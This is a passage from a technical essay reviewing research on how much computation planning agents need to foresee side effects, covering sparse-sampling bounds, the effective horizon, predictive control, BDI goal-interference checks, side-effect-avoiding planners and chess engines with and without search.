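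There is no general way to avoid exponential growth, however. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which each of two actions leads to a different new state, and one randomly chosen state at the bottom contains the only reward. A planner that knows the tree only through a simulator has no information about where the reward is. At a depth of 20, it could be in any of about a million states. A single disaster at the bottom would be just as hard to find. A planner that could read the rules of its world, rather than only simulate them, might find either one directly.

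Sharing samples can help when different actions lead to similar states. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, draw one set of possible states for each future step and use it to evaluate every candidate action. They weight each state by the probability that the action leads there, divided by the probability that the planner sampled it. With 1,000 states per step and ten actions in each, a search of depth 459 evaluates about 4.6 billion combinations of state, action and next state. They prove that the samples needed for a given accuracy can grow polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the possible results of different actions overlap enough. Sharing does not help in the tree with one hidden reward, because its branches never meet.

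A planner can also use a better estimate than zero at the bottom of the tree. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes a version of the recursion that uses a learned value there. If the learned values are wrong by at most e, the error they introduce at the top of a tree of depth k is at most γᵏe. If γ = 0.99 and the learned values are wrong by at most 2% of the maximum value, the planner needs 69 steps of lookahead to reduce this error to 1% or less, instead of the 459 it needs when it uses zero, and it needs no lookahead if the learned values are wrong by at most 1%.

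### When random continuations are informative

Programs that learn by trial and error often succeed at tasks where worst-case results imply they would fail. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They listed every state in 155 environments from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds, some of them limited to short episodes, so that they could calculate exactly which actions were best.

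In about two-thirds of the environments, a very simple rule was optimal. The rule is to pick the action that would give the best results on average if the agent acted completely at random afterward. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal solution within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments where this rule works, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the rule into an algorithm called GORP, short for "greedy over random policy". At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. If an episode has T steps and each step offers A actions, GORP simulates

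T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ steps, where H = k + log m/log A.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H with which GORP has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal solution. It combines the depth of exhaustive search with the number of random continuations, so it can be a fraction.

In one example, only a single sequence of actions earns any reward. If there are 30 steps with two possible actions at each, choosing randomly after the correct first action succeeds about once in 537 million tries, so the effective horizon is about as long as the whole task.

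In the other example, each correct action adds one point until the first mistake, after which the agent can earn nothing more. The agent receives all its points at the end, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead would see no reward. But trying one random continuation after each possible first action is enough to identify the correct one, because every continuation earns at least one point after the correct action and none after a wrong one. The effective horizon is therefore short, even though the reward comes late and the mistake is irreversible.

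Real games fall between these extremes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which offers three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million simulated steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO needs fewer than 1.5 million. Across the environments, the ranking by effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by PPO's actual learning time, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound.

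For side-effect checks, this suggests that a planner can often detect distant harm without planning the distant future in detail. If an action wastes fuel or breaks a tool that almost any later activity needs, average results after the action will be worse, even if the later activity is unskilled. But random continuations won't reveal harm that only a skilled plan would encounter. For example, if an agent melts down the one part it needs for a factory, the average score is zero with or without the part, because random actions would never have built the factory.

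The agent can reduce this problem by using a competent policy for the continuations instead of a random one. GORP allows this, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that their measure also predicted how much a pre-trained policy would speed up learning. Continuations from a policy that usually succeeds in building factories would quickly show that the missing part matters. But this works only for projects the policy can already complete.

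A planner also can't rely on the effective horizon to decide in advance how far to look. Calculating it normally requires a full table of the environment, and a planner with that table could solve the problem directly. The 155 environments are deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate the effective horizon for full-length Atari games, but GORP outperformed at least one of the two leading learning algorithms in five of the seven games they tried.

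### Disturbances that fade

Control theory gives a different reason to expect a short lookahead to work. Distant events may hardly affect what the agent should do now.

Imagine a cart that should stay near the centre line of a road. At each step it pays half the square of its distance from the line, plus the square of the distance it moves sideways. It is on the line now, but in 20 steps it must be one metre to the left to pass an obstacle. If xₜ is its distance from the line at step t, setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

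xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ = 2.5xₜ.

This equation holds if the cart's distance from the line doubles at every step. The cart should therefore be about half a metre from the line one step before the obstacle, a quarter of a metre two steps before, and so on. Its first move should be less than two millionths of a metre.

The cart loses very little by ignoring the obstacle until it is close. If it plans from the start, the penalty for getting into position is 0.5. The penalty is 0.501 if the cart notices the obstacle five steps ahead and 0.6 if it notices two steps ahead, but it doubles to 1 with only one step's notice. These figures exclude the penalty for being off the line at the obstacle itself, which is the same in every case.

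Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, proved a general version of this. They studied systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the action, w is an outside disturbance, and the matrices A and B can change over time. If a disturbance at one step changes, the best state at another step changes by at most a constant times λᵈ, where d is the number of steps between them and λ is a fading factor below 1.

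At each step, the controller plans k steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Its regret, which measures how much worse it performs than a controller that knows the whole future, is at most on the order of λᵏT over a task of T steps, where λ < 1. To keep the total regret constant as T grows, k only has to grow with the logarithm of T.

With a fading factor of 0.5 and a million steps, 20 steps of lookahead are about enough, since 0.5²⁰ × 1,000,000 is just under 1. A billion steps would need only 30. These figures leave out the constants in the theorem, which add a fixed number of steps. Finding each short plan also takes little computation, unlike running the tree searches. When the costs are quadratic, as in the cart example, standard methods find the best k-step plan in time proportional to k.

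How quickly effects fade depends on how expensive it is to change course. For systems that can reach any state in one step, Lin and colleagues prove that this value of the fading factor suffices:

λ = 1 − 2/(√(1 + 2ℓ/μ) + 1).

Here μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the cost of being away from the best state, and ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature of the cost of moving. For the cart, μ = 1 and ℓ = 4, so λ is exactly 0.5. If sideways movement cost 100 times as much, λ would rise to 0.93, and a million-step task would need about 195 steps of lookahead. As the cost of reversing changes rises, λ approaches 1 and the effects of a choice last longer.

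Irreversible actions violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the system to be controllable, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps. An agent that has burned its only fuel or broken its only tool can't do that. Lin and colleagues also assume that states and actions have no limits, which excludes a fuel tank that can run empty. The costs must be smooth and curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't cover either-or choices or a bridge that suddenly collapses. The controller must also predict the next k steps exactly.

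Suppose the cart comes to a fork between two one-way roads, one of which ends at a broken bridge 1,000 steps later. The bridge determines which road the cart should take, but looking 20 steps ahead doesn't reveal it.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) extends the argument to imperfect predictions, constraints and nonlinear systems. The lookahead must be long enough, and the prediction errors small enough, to keep the controller within a certain distance of the best path. Under those conditions, a lookahead proportional to the logarithm of the task's length can still make the average extra cost per step shrink towards zero, if predictions improve over time. This result covers systems with some irreversible actions only if the controller never strays far enough to take a disastrous one. In *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control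 for Slow-Fast Systems* (2025), randomly generated linear problems typically showed the same exponential fading, so errors in modelling the distant future affected the first action much less than errors in modelling the near future.

The distant goal's effect on the first move can shrink in the same way. If the cart had to be one metre to the right of the line in 20 steps instead of one metre to the left, its first move would change by about three millionths of a metre. Huang and Song (2026), in *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*, prove that changing the reward for the final state alters the first action by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

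This supports Yudkowsky's view that agents with different distant goals can do much the same things for a long time. A planner could use the wrong final reward and still choose almost the right first action. But Huang and Song's result is local. It applies to smooth problems in which the agent stays near a steady way of operating and the final rewards are similar enough to keep it there. They also prove it for plans that meet the usual first-order conditions for optimality, and a further test is needed to confirm that such plans are optimal. Building factories that will eventually make either paperclips or something else might fit these conditions for a while, but choosing an irreversible design that can make only one of them would not.

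Engineers can partly guard against irreversible actions by requiring every short plan to end in a safe resting state. Lin and colleagues use such a rule in one of their proofs, and note that it came from earlier work on systems with constraints. After taking the first step of a plan that ends at rest, the agent can follow the remaining steps and stay at rest for one more, so it always has at least one permitted plan as long as its predictions are correct. For example, a drone that plans only ten steps ahead will never run out of power in mid-air if each plan must end at a charging point. The rule replaces the longer forward check, but it also forbids any journey with more than ten steps between charging points.

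### Choosing by a local score

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse planners that score each available action and take the highest-scoring one, without simulating the future. They argue that language models reasoning step by step often work this way, and they prove several results about how badly such planners can perform.

Suppose action a scores higher than action b. We can then design a world in which neither action earns anything immediately, but b leads to a reward of M at the next step and a leads to nothing. The planner takes a and gets zero. Since M can be as large as we like, there is no limit on how much the planner can lose.

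A wider search doesn't solve this. Beam search keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores and discards the rest. Wang and colleagues construct a world with one good first action, which scores 0, and B + 1 useless ones, which each score 1. After the first step, the useless actions fill every place in the beam and the search discards the good one.

Looking one step beyond the immediate result does solve these examples, because the planner then sees the reward of M. But a slightly longer delay would defeat that planner too. Wang and colleagues analyse a planner that adds up the next k rewards, including the immediate one, and uses the local score to break ties. Over a task of H steps, they construct a world in which it loses at least

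R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The world consists of a series of choices, each followed by a reward one step after the planner stops looking. The planner sees a tie every time, and the score always breaks it the wrong way.

With H = 101, the planner misses 20 rewards when k = 4, 10 when k = 9, and 2 when k = 49. The loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/(k + 1), much more slowly than the exponential decline in the control-theory results.

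In this construction, the planner returns to the main path after each wrong choice, so it misses only one reward per mistake. If the first choice were irreversible, with one branch that gave a reward of R at every step from the fifth onwards and another that never gave any, a planner with k = 4 could lose 97R instead of 20R. The formula therefore gives a loss that can occur, but larger losses are possible.

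All these results allow the score to be a poor guide to the future. Wang and colleagues say that it need not estimate an action's long-term return. If the score were the true long-term value of each action, taking the highest-scoring action would be optimal by definition, without any lookahead. The propositions therefore do not apply to an agent with a good learned value function, because it has already done the work of looking ahead during training.

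The learned function provides a strong guarantee by itself only if it is very accurate. If its estimates for states are wrong by at most e, choosing by immediate reward plus discounted estimate can lose 2γe at each decision and 2γe/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, errors of one ten-thousandth of the maximum value can add up to a loss of about 2% of the maximum. Errors may also be much larger in unfamiliar situations. The propositions show that a score can't be reliable in a world if it was fixed without regard to that world's delayed consequences. They don't show that language models can't plan without explicit lookahead, because that depends on what the models' scores contain, which experiments have to establish.

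### When a short horizon is safe

A planner can sometimes prove that it has looked far enough ahead for a particular decision. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action leads another by more than γᵏ/(1 − γ) after k steps, nothing that happens later can reverse their order. For γ = 0.9 and k = 20, a lead of 1.22 is enough, when the maximum possible value is 10. The planner can therefore stop earlier when one action is clearly better than when the actions are close.

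Without discounting, a proof needs some other limit on late losses, and reversibility can provide one. Suppose the agent is choosing between actions a and b, and it could always get from the result of a to the result of b while losing at most D. Choosing a then can't turn out more than D worse than choosing b, because the agent could switch and continue as if it had chosen b. D must include any harm caused by the time spent switching. Small losses can still add up over many decisions, so in a long task the effects of mistakes must also fade, as they do for the cart.

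If some choices are irreversible, planning with a short horizon is safe only if something else replaces the missing lookahead. This can be an accurate value function or a rule that every short plan must end in a state from which the agent can continue. Random or learned continuations of the plan can also work if they are good enough to encounter the later harm.

A planner can save much computation by looking further ahead only before irreversible choices. Over a million steps, planning a single course of action 20 steps ahead at every step takes 20 million simulated steps. If ten of the choices are irreversible and each has two options, simulating one continuation of each option for a million steps adds another 20 million. Looking all the way to the end at every step would take about 500 billion. The saving depends on recognising the ten choices before they are made, and on having a policy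 that makes each long continuation realistic.

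## Experiments with planning programs that check their own subgoals

Proofs can establish an upper bound on the work a check takes. To measure the actual work, researchers have compared the running times of agents with and without checks. Many of these experiments used agents that pick plans from a library. Such an agent already has a way to achieve each goal, so the extra computation goes mainly into keeping the goals from interfering with one another.

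### Guarding what later steps need

Researchers call these programs belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because they store beliefs about the world, goals to achieve, and intentions they have committed to. A programmer writes the plans, and each plan can include subgoals that have their own plans. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) reproduces a common example in which a Mars rover has to test the soil at site A. The rover's plan has three subgoals: drive to A, analyse the soil, and send the results to the lander. The rover has two plans for sending the results, one of which involves driving closer to the lander first.

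Threats arise when an agent interleaves steps from different plans, as Yao (2017) points out in *Robust execution of belief-desire-intention-based agent programs*. For example, a rover that has to analyse soil at site A and photograph site B might arrive at A and then leave for B before analysing the soil.

Most software for building BDI agents left this problem to the programmer. According to *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Jason, JACK, 2APL and many other platforms did not detect interactions between goals. An agent could still work well if its programmer had written plans that didn't clash. The programmer had then done the computation in advance, which is a form of amortisation.

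*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) describes how agents can do this checking themselves. When a plan brings about a condition that a later step needs, the agent guards that condition until the step is finished. Before each action, it compares the action's effects with the guarded conditions and postpones the action if they conflict. The rover would guard "the rover is at A" until it had analysed the soil, and would postpone the drive to B until then. An action with four effects needs only four look-ups in a table of guarded conditions, however many goals the agent has.

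Guards alone can cause a deadlock. Suppose one guard keeps the rover at site A until it has analysed the soil. The rover has also loaded a reference sample for site B into its only instrument, and a second guard keeps the sample there until the rover reaches B. The soil analysis can't start until the instrument is empty, and the drive to B can't start until the analysis is finished, so the rover does nothing.

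The agent can avoid this by checking summary information before it adopts a new goal. The summary for the soil test shows that the rover must stay at A with an empty instrument, and the summary for site B shows that it must load the instrument and drive away. These goals clash whichever plans the agent picks, so it finishes the first before it starts the second. If the summaries show only that two goals may clash, the agent can start both and rely on the guards, but it then risks a deadlock.

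Early tests suggested that such checks take little time. *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland, 2002) restricted goals to a simple class whose consistency an agent can test efficiently, and found that keeping them consistent took no significant computation. A later system, X-JACK, added the guards and summaries to the commercial platform JACK, along with reasoning about shared resources and about single steps that help several goals at once. Its developers compared it with ordinary JACK in situations designed to strain the new reasoning and in others closer to real applications. The extra reasoning took little time, even when the goals interacted a lot. Its benefit was statistically significant even with relatively little interaction.

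These results are good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim in one kind of case, where the agent has a stored library of plans and their effects. The agent can look up what driving to B would do to the soil test instead of working it out.

### Keeping a running total

Shaw and colleagues tested an agent that also kept track of limited resources such as energy. They first proved that it is NP-complete, in general, to decide whether some choice and ordering of plans achieves every goal without running out of any resource.

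The proof turns a logical puzzle into a set of subgoals. Each clause of the puzzle, such as "a or b or not c", becomes a subgoal with three alternative plans, one for each option. The agent has one unit of resource a, and the plans for "a" and "not a" both use it up, so the agent can't choose both. But it can use one plan to satisfy every clause that contains the same option. If the agent achieves all the subgoals, it has solved the puzzle.

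The agent in the experiment used a much simpler check. It kept a running total of the resources its current goals required, and accepted a new goal only if enough were left. Shaw and colleagues gave it 30 goals and five types of resource, and compared it with an agent that started every goal without checking. They ran each set-up 50 times, with low, medium and high supplies.

The checking agent achieved every goal it started. With low and medium supplies, it achieved between 36% and 96% more goals than the other agent, which wasted resources on goals it couldn't finish. The two agents took similar amounts of time. With high supplies, both agents achieved all the goals. The checking agent was slightly faster because plans that use the fewest resources often also have fewer steps.

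In another test, with 20 goals, Shaw and colleagues combined this check with reasoning about harmful and helpful side effects. The agent that did no checking now failed to achieve all its goals even with high supplies, because its plans undid one another's effects. The checking agent achieved more goals in less time because it used one plan for several goals when possible and avoided plans that would fail.

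The simulation's design helped keep the relative overhead of the checks low. Every action in the resource test took 50 milliseconds, during which a 2 GHz processor like the one used in the test goes through 100 million cycles per core. A check that took a few thousand operations would add very little to the running time. Real rovers act far more slowly, so the comparison is fair for them, but it would be less fair for an agent whose actions are themselves computations.

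Using a running total to avoid the NP-complete problem can also make the plan worse. If the three errands need 60%, 50% and 50% of a tank and the largest arrives first, the agent accepts it and has to refuse the other two, which are worth more together.

### Comparing goals in pairs

Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf, in *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, measured how the cost of checking grows with the number of goals. They used Jadex, another BDI platform, where the programmer specifies which goals take priority over which others and how many goals of one type the agent may pursue at once. The agent consults these rules only when a goal becomes available or stops being active.

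The main example is a cleaning robot that looks for waste by day, patrols at night, carries any waste it finds to a bin, and recharges its battery when necessary. Recharging takes priority over everything else. The robot may pursue only one piece of waste at a time, and nearer pieces take priority.

In an artificial test, Pokahr and colleagues made every goal compete with every other and removed all the actions, so the agent only had to manage its goals. The time spent deciding between goals grew with the square of their number, as expected from the number of pairs. With more than 100 goals, the agent spent 90% of its time on these decisions, but they still took less than 100 milliseconds even for 500 goals.

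When the cleaning robot started with 100 pieces of waste and actually had to collect them, deliberation never took more than 14% of its time. This is one of the few measurements we can compare with Yudkowsky's supposed 5%. If deliberation time grows with the square of the number of goals, going from 100 goals to 101 raises it by about 2%. Since deliberation takes at most 14% of the total, the extra goal adds at most about 0.3% to the robot's total time, not counting the time to collect the extra piece of waste.

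However, most of the robot's comparisons concern which piece of waste is nearest, and picking up the pieces in the wrong order would do no lasting harm. Pokahr and colleagues also list several limitations of their method. It compares goals only in pairs, so a programmer can't specify that two goals together matter more than a third. It doesn't detect conflicts between plans for different goals, such as two plans that need the same tool. If two subgoals conflict, it doesn't look for another that would avoid the problem. They warn that the 14% figure can't easily be generalised to other applications.

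### When summaries help and when they add work

The proofs suggest that summaries can save an enormous amount of search, but only if the planner finds a solution before it has to expand the details. Clement, Durfee and Barrett tested this on two kinds of problem in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*.

In one experiment, vehicles have to evacuate people from places along a ring of single-lane roads without colliding. When two vehicles each have three places to visit, the program can determine from the summaries near the top of the plans that the evacuation is safe if one vehicle finishes before the other starts, which takes 16 steps. The best schedule takes only seven, with one vehicle pausing for a step to let the other go by, but the program has to examine more detailed plans to find it.

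Clement and colleagues generated 24 such problems, with up to four vehicles and 12 locations. Their program used summaries to decide which plans to expand first and which alternatives to try. Within a limit of 3,500 search states, it found the best schedule for 13 problems. A method that ignored summaries and began with the plans that had the fewest subplans solved 12, but examined ten to a hundred times as many states on most problems. Two other methods without summaries solved only three. Clement and colleagues counted states instead of seconds so that differences in programming wouldn't distort the comparison. But processing summaries may add time to each state, so the program's advantage in time could be smaller.

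The other experiment did measure time. Clement and colleagues generated 80 problems in which teams of two to five Mars rovers had to visit scientific sites without blocking one another's paths, while sharing a radio channel to the lander. The researchers solved the problems with ASPEN, a planning system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the schedules contained between 180 and 1,300 tasks.

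Summaries worked best when the radio channel was the only shared resource. Every movement uses the channel, so a detailed schedule contains a separate constraint for each movement. A summary combines these into one constraint for the rover's whole trip. ASPEN found solutions almost immediately with summaries, while the same problems were difficult without them.

Summaries helped much less when the paths were the only shared resource. A rover rarely uses the same path twice, so its summary was about as long as the detailed plan. ASPEN was still faster with summaries on most of these problems, but on many it was notably slower. In those cases, the only solutions were deep in the detailed plans, and ASPEN wasted time searching every level above them.

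Clement and colleagues suggest avoiding this waste by checking, before planning starts, whether the summaries are much shorter than the plans. A designer can do this because a program computes the summaries in advance. Where they aren't much shorter, the planner can go straight to the details. Clement and colleagues left testing this idea to future work. The check would avoid time wasted on long summaries, but a short summary can also waste time if no solution exists near the top.

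When different agents hold different parts of a plan, they must also communicate to check it, which can be slow even when the comparisons themselves take almost no time. Clement and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three agents have plans ten levels deep, each plan has three subplans, and a solution exists at the fifth level. With a delay of one second per message and a connection of 100 kilobytes per second, their formula gives about six minutes for sending one summary at a time (363 messages), 41 minutes for sending everything at once (three messages, about 246 megabytes), and 40 seconds for sending two levels at a time (nine messages, about 3.3 megabytes).

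### Deciding how often to check again

An agent can also reduce the computation spent on checking by checking less often. In 1988, Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed that an agent use its existing plans as a filter. The agent first tests whether a new option is compatible with those plans. It considers the option carefully only if the option is compatible or looks valuable enough to justify changing the plans.

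Suppose that carefully considering an option takes 1,000 units of computation and checking its compatibility with existing plans takes ten. If 90 of 100 options conflict with those plans, checking compatibility first reduces the total from 100,000 units to 11,000. But the agent will occasionally reject an option that was better than its current plan.

To test this idea, Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated world in which a robot pushes tiles into holes to earn points (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). Objects appear and disappear while the robot is thinking. Researchers can adjust features of the world, such as how fast it changes, and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment. They contrasted their approach with attempts to build every decision into an agent in advance, and left open whether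 such attempts could work in complex domains.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a version of Tileworld to compare bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed quickly. Other researchers later replicated and extended these results.

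For example, suppose that planning takes as long as two moves and that a hole is 20 moves away. A bold agent, which plans only once, reaches the hole in the time it takes to make 22 moves. A cautious agent, which plans before every move, takes as long as 60 moves. But if the hole disappears after the fifth move, the bold agent makes another 15 useless moves, while the cautious one switches to a different hole straight away.

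The agent can do better than either if it reconsiders only when something relevant has changed. To do this, it has to notice changes and quickly tell which are relevant. It can check them against the guarded conditions, since a change that affects none of these can't invalidate the plan, although it may make a better plan possible.

In Tileworld, an agent that checks too rarely loses some points and goes on to the next hole. The experiments therefore show how to balance thinking time against wasted effort, but provide little evidence about plans in which one unchecked step can ruin everything that follows.

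### Protecting other agents' plans and goals

All these agents protect their existing goals. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues studied planners that protect what others may want to do afterwards. Their approach resembles the bonus for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, but it also accounts for what other agents can do. For example, a tall robot can still reach an object it has put on a high shelf, but a shorter robot can't.

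They distinguish three types of side effect. A fluent is a condition that can change over time, and a fluent side effect is any change to one that isn't part of the planner's goal. A policy side effect stops another agent from reaching its goal in the way it intended. A goal side effect makes the other agent's goal impossible to reach in any way.

The main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. If the truck takes the direct route, a beaver can no longer reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon can no longer reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. Cleaning the right ones lets the beaver reach the tree and lets the raccoon reach the fountain by a different path from the one it had planned. This lowers the score for goal side effects from three to one.

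Klassen and colleagues translated each task into an ordinary planning problem with penalties, so that an existing planner would find the plan with the fewest side effects. To minimise fluent side effects, the new problem requires the planner to go through all the conditions after it has reached its goal and mark each one as changed or unchanged. Marking a change adds one penalty point, so the plan with the lowest penalty changes as few conditions as possible.

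To check for policy side effects, the program needs a list of the other agents' plans. For each plan, it works backwards from the goal to find what must be true at each step for the remaining steps to succeed. The plan still works if the other agent can start it from at least one of those steps.

Goal side effects take more work to check. Once the planner has reached its own goal, it saves a copy of the situation and tries to achieve one of the other agents' goals from there. It then restores the copy and tries the next goal. If it gives up on a goal, it incurs a penalty. Each goal adds a planning problem, as with the bonus for future tasks.

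Klassen and colleagues tried this on the truck and on three adapted standard test domains. In these, they treated aircraft, warehouse hoists and floor-painting robots as separate agents, as described in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*. The planning times below, in seconds, are for some of the problems and exclude translation, which took from under one second to about 50.

| Problem | Ordinary planning | Fewest fluent side effects | Fewest policy side effects | Fewest goal side effects |
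|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| Floor painting, hardest case | 0.5 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 97.2 |
| Warehouse | 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Warehouse, objects doubled | 0.4 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| Warehouse, objects tripled | 0.4 | 163.5 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

Avoiding side effects multiplied planning time by at least ten, and by about 400 in the worst case. Ordinary planning took almost the same time on every problem, about half a second, so much of that time may have been start-up time. If so, the true ratios are even higher.

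These figures are very different from the BDI results because the programs do different things. An X-JACK agent compares known plans and postpones one if they clash. Klassen and colleagues' planner has to find the plan with the fewest side effects out of all possible plans. Looking for any plan whose side effects are acceptable could take much less time, and counting the fluent side effects of one finished plan would take almost none. The times for goal side effects come from a different planner, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the other columns.

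The extra computation prevented harm. Across the ten original problems, ordinary plans spoiled 40 of the other agents' listed plans, and the planner that protected those plans reduced this to 11. Ordinary plans made six listed goals impossible, and the planner that protected goals reduced this to one. But in seven of the ten problems, the ordinary plan hadn't blocked any listed goals, so the goal-protecting planner spent between 14 and 56 seconds protecting goals that weren't in danger, though finding that out would have required some kind of check.

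Making as few changes as possible was a poor substitute for checking, since it still spoiled 33 plans and blocked four goals. In one floor-painting problem, it cut the number of changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. A standing constraint against unnecessary change is easy to state, but this result shows that one small change can matter more than several larger ones.

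### The effects that designers write down

In all these experiments, a person told the agent what its actions could affect. Shaw and colleagues built their models by hand, and the Jadex robot's programmers specified which goals had priority. Klassen and colleagues supplied the lists of other agents' goals and plans. They note that their method can't protect a vase unless the description of the world distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one.

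Programs can do part of this work. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) presents techniques for automatically extracting a large plan's preconditions and effects from its smaller steps. It also describes an earlier planner that used a weaker kind of summary to find tasks that might help or threaten others, and explored those tasks first. Even this weaker summary greatly reduced how often the planner had to go back and try something else. But an automatic summary can contain only effects that somebody has already listed for the individual steps.

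The lists also make the agents look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. Shaw and colleagues' agent achieved every goal it started, but in a simulation where plans failed only for reasons included in the agent's model. To measure reliability, researchers would have to hide some effects from the agent and count the failures. They could also measure how much computation the agent needs to discover the hidden effects, which Pollock's work suggests could be the largest part of the total computation.

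Writing a complete list of side effects for a realistic setting would be a huge task. A household robot with 1,000 types of action and 10,000 conditions to track would have ten million pairs of an action and a condition. In nearly all of them, the action does not affect the condition, so a designer would fill in the few that seem important and leave the rest blank. If one blank in 100,000 were wrong, the robot's actions would have about 100 side effects that checking the list would not detect.

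Klassen and colleagues expect that planners will eventually learn descriptions of the world from data. Such descriptions would probably include many effects that no designer would have thought to list, though some would be wrong. They would also include many irrelevant objects, which could slow planning. In the warehouse problems, tripling the number of objects made no difference to ordinary planning time, but it made minimising fluent side effects 23 times slower. Klassen and colleagues attribute this slowdown to their program's simple method of writing out every possible combination of actions and objects, and they expect that a better translation could reduce it.

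## Measurements of lookahead in chess programs and in people

The rules of chess specify every legal move and exactly how it changes the board, so nobody has to write down separately what each action can affect. A player who overlooks a harmful consequence has either not looked far enough ahead or misjudged the resulting position, and researchers can measure both. This makes chess a good test of whether strong play comes from checking every move against its distant consequences.

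### How search and evaluation share the work

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 24 million ways to play the next five half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) and about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten. No program can follow all of these to the end of the game. Programs search some of them and rely on an evaluation, which is an estimate, made without further search, of how good a position is.

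Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches to a certain depth, skipping lines that look unpromising, and evaluates the positions it reaches with a fast neural network. It then works backwards from those positions, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for Stockfish.

AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, use two outputs of a neural network. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value predicts the result of the game. In each simulation, the program follows moves that have a high probability or have turned out well so far, until it reaches a new position. It then records that position's value instead of searching further. After a few hundred simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

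These programs choose every move for its estimated effect on the game's result, as Yudkowsky assumed when he compared planning with chess. Researchers can find out how much of the programs' strength comes from looking ahead during the game by switching off the search.

### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament between programs with and without search. They measured strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points. They also tested each program on 10,000 puzzles that required finding a whole winning sequence of moves.

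| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero: puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela: rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela: puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The policy alone plays the move with the highest probability. The value network alone tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position it rates highest, so it still looks one half-move ahead. Adding search to Leela's value network raises its rating by 440 Elo points, enough to score about 93% against the same network without search.

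Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to predict the winning chances that Stockfish calculated for each move. The training data covered 15.3 billion moves from ten million games, and Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each. The largest version of the network reached an Elo rating of 2299 without search, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

This network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, so Ruoss and colleagues described its play as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings run well above face-to-face ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to think.

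Later networks do better with less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report a rating of 2374 for a network that plays straight from its policy and uses about a 56th of the computation per move that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network needs. Trying every legal move and comparing the values raises the rating to 2466 but takes about 20 times as much computation. Search is still useful. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela program, which searches, it added over 100 points, and versions of this program beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

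Networks without search do worst when the win is far away. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe and colleagues' network on positions in which the player can force checkmate. It solved 99.9% of those with a mate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four, and 58.0% in five.

The decline occurs partly because longer puzzles give the network more chances to go wrong, and partly because the first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets further away. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the two sets of puzzles are comparable, dividing the network's success rate on mates in five (58.0%) by its rate on mates in four (77.2%) therefore gives how often it finds the first move of a mate in five. The result is about 75%, compared with about 99% for a mate in two.

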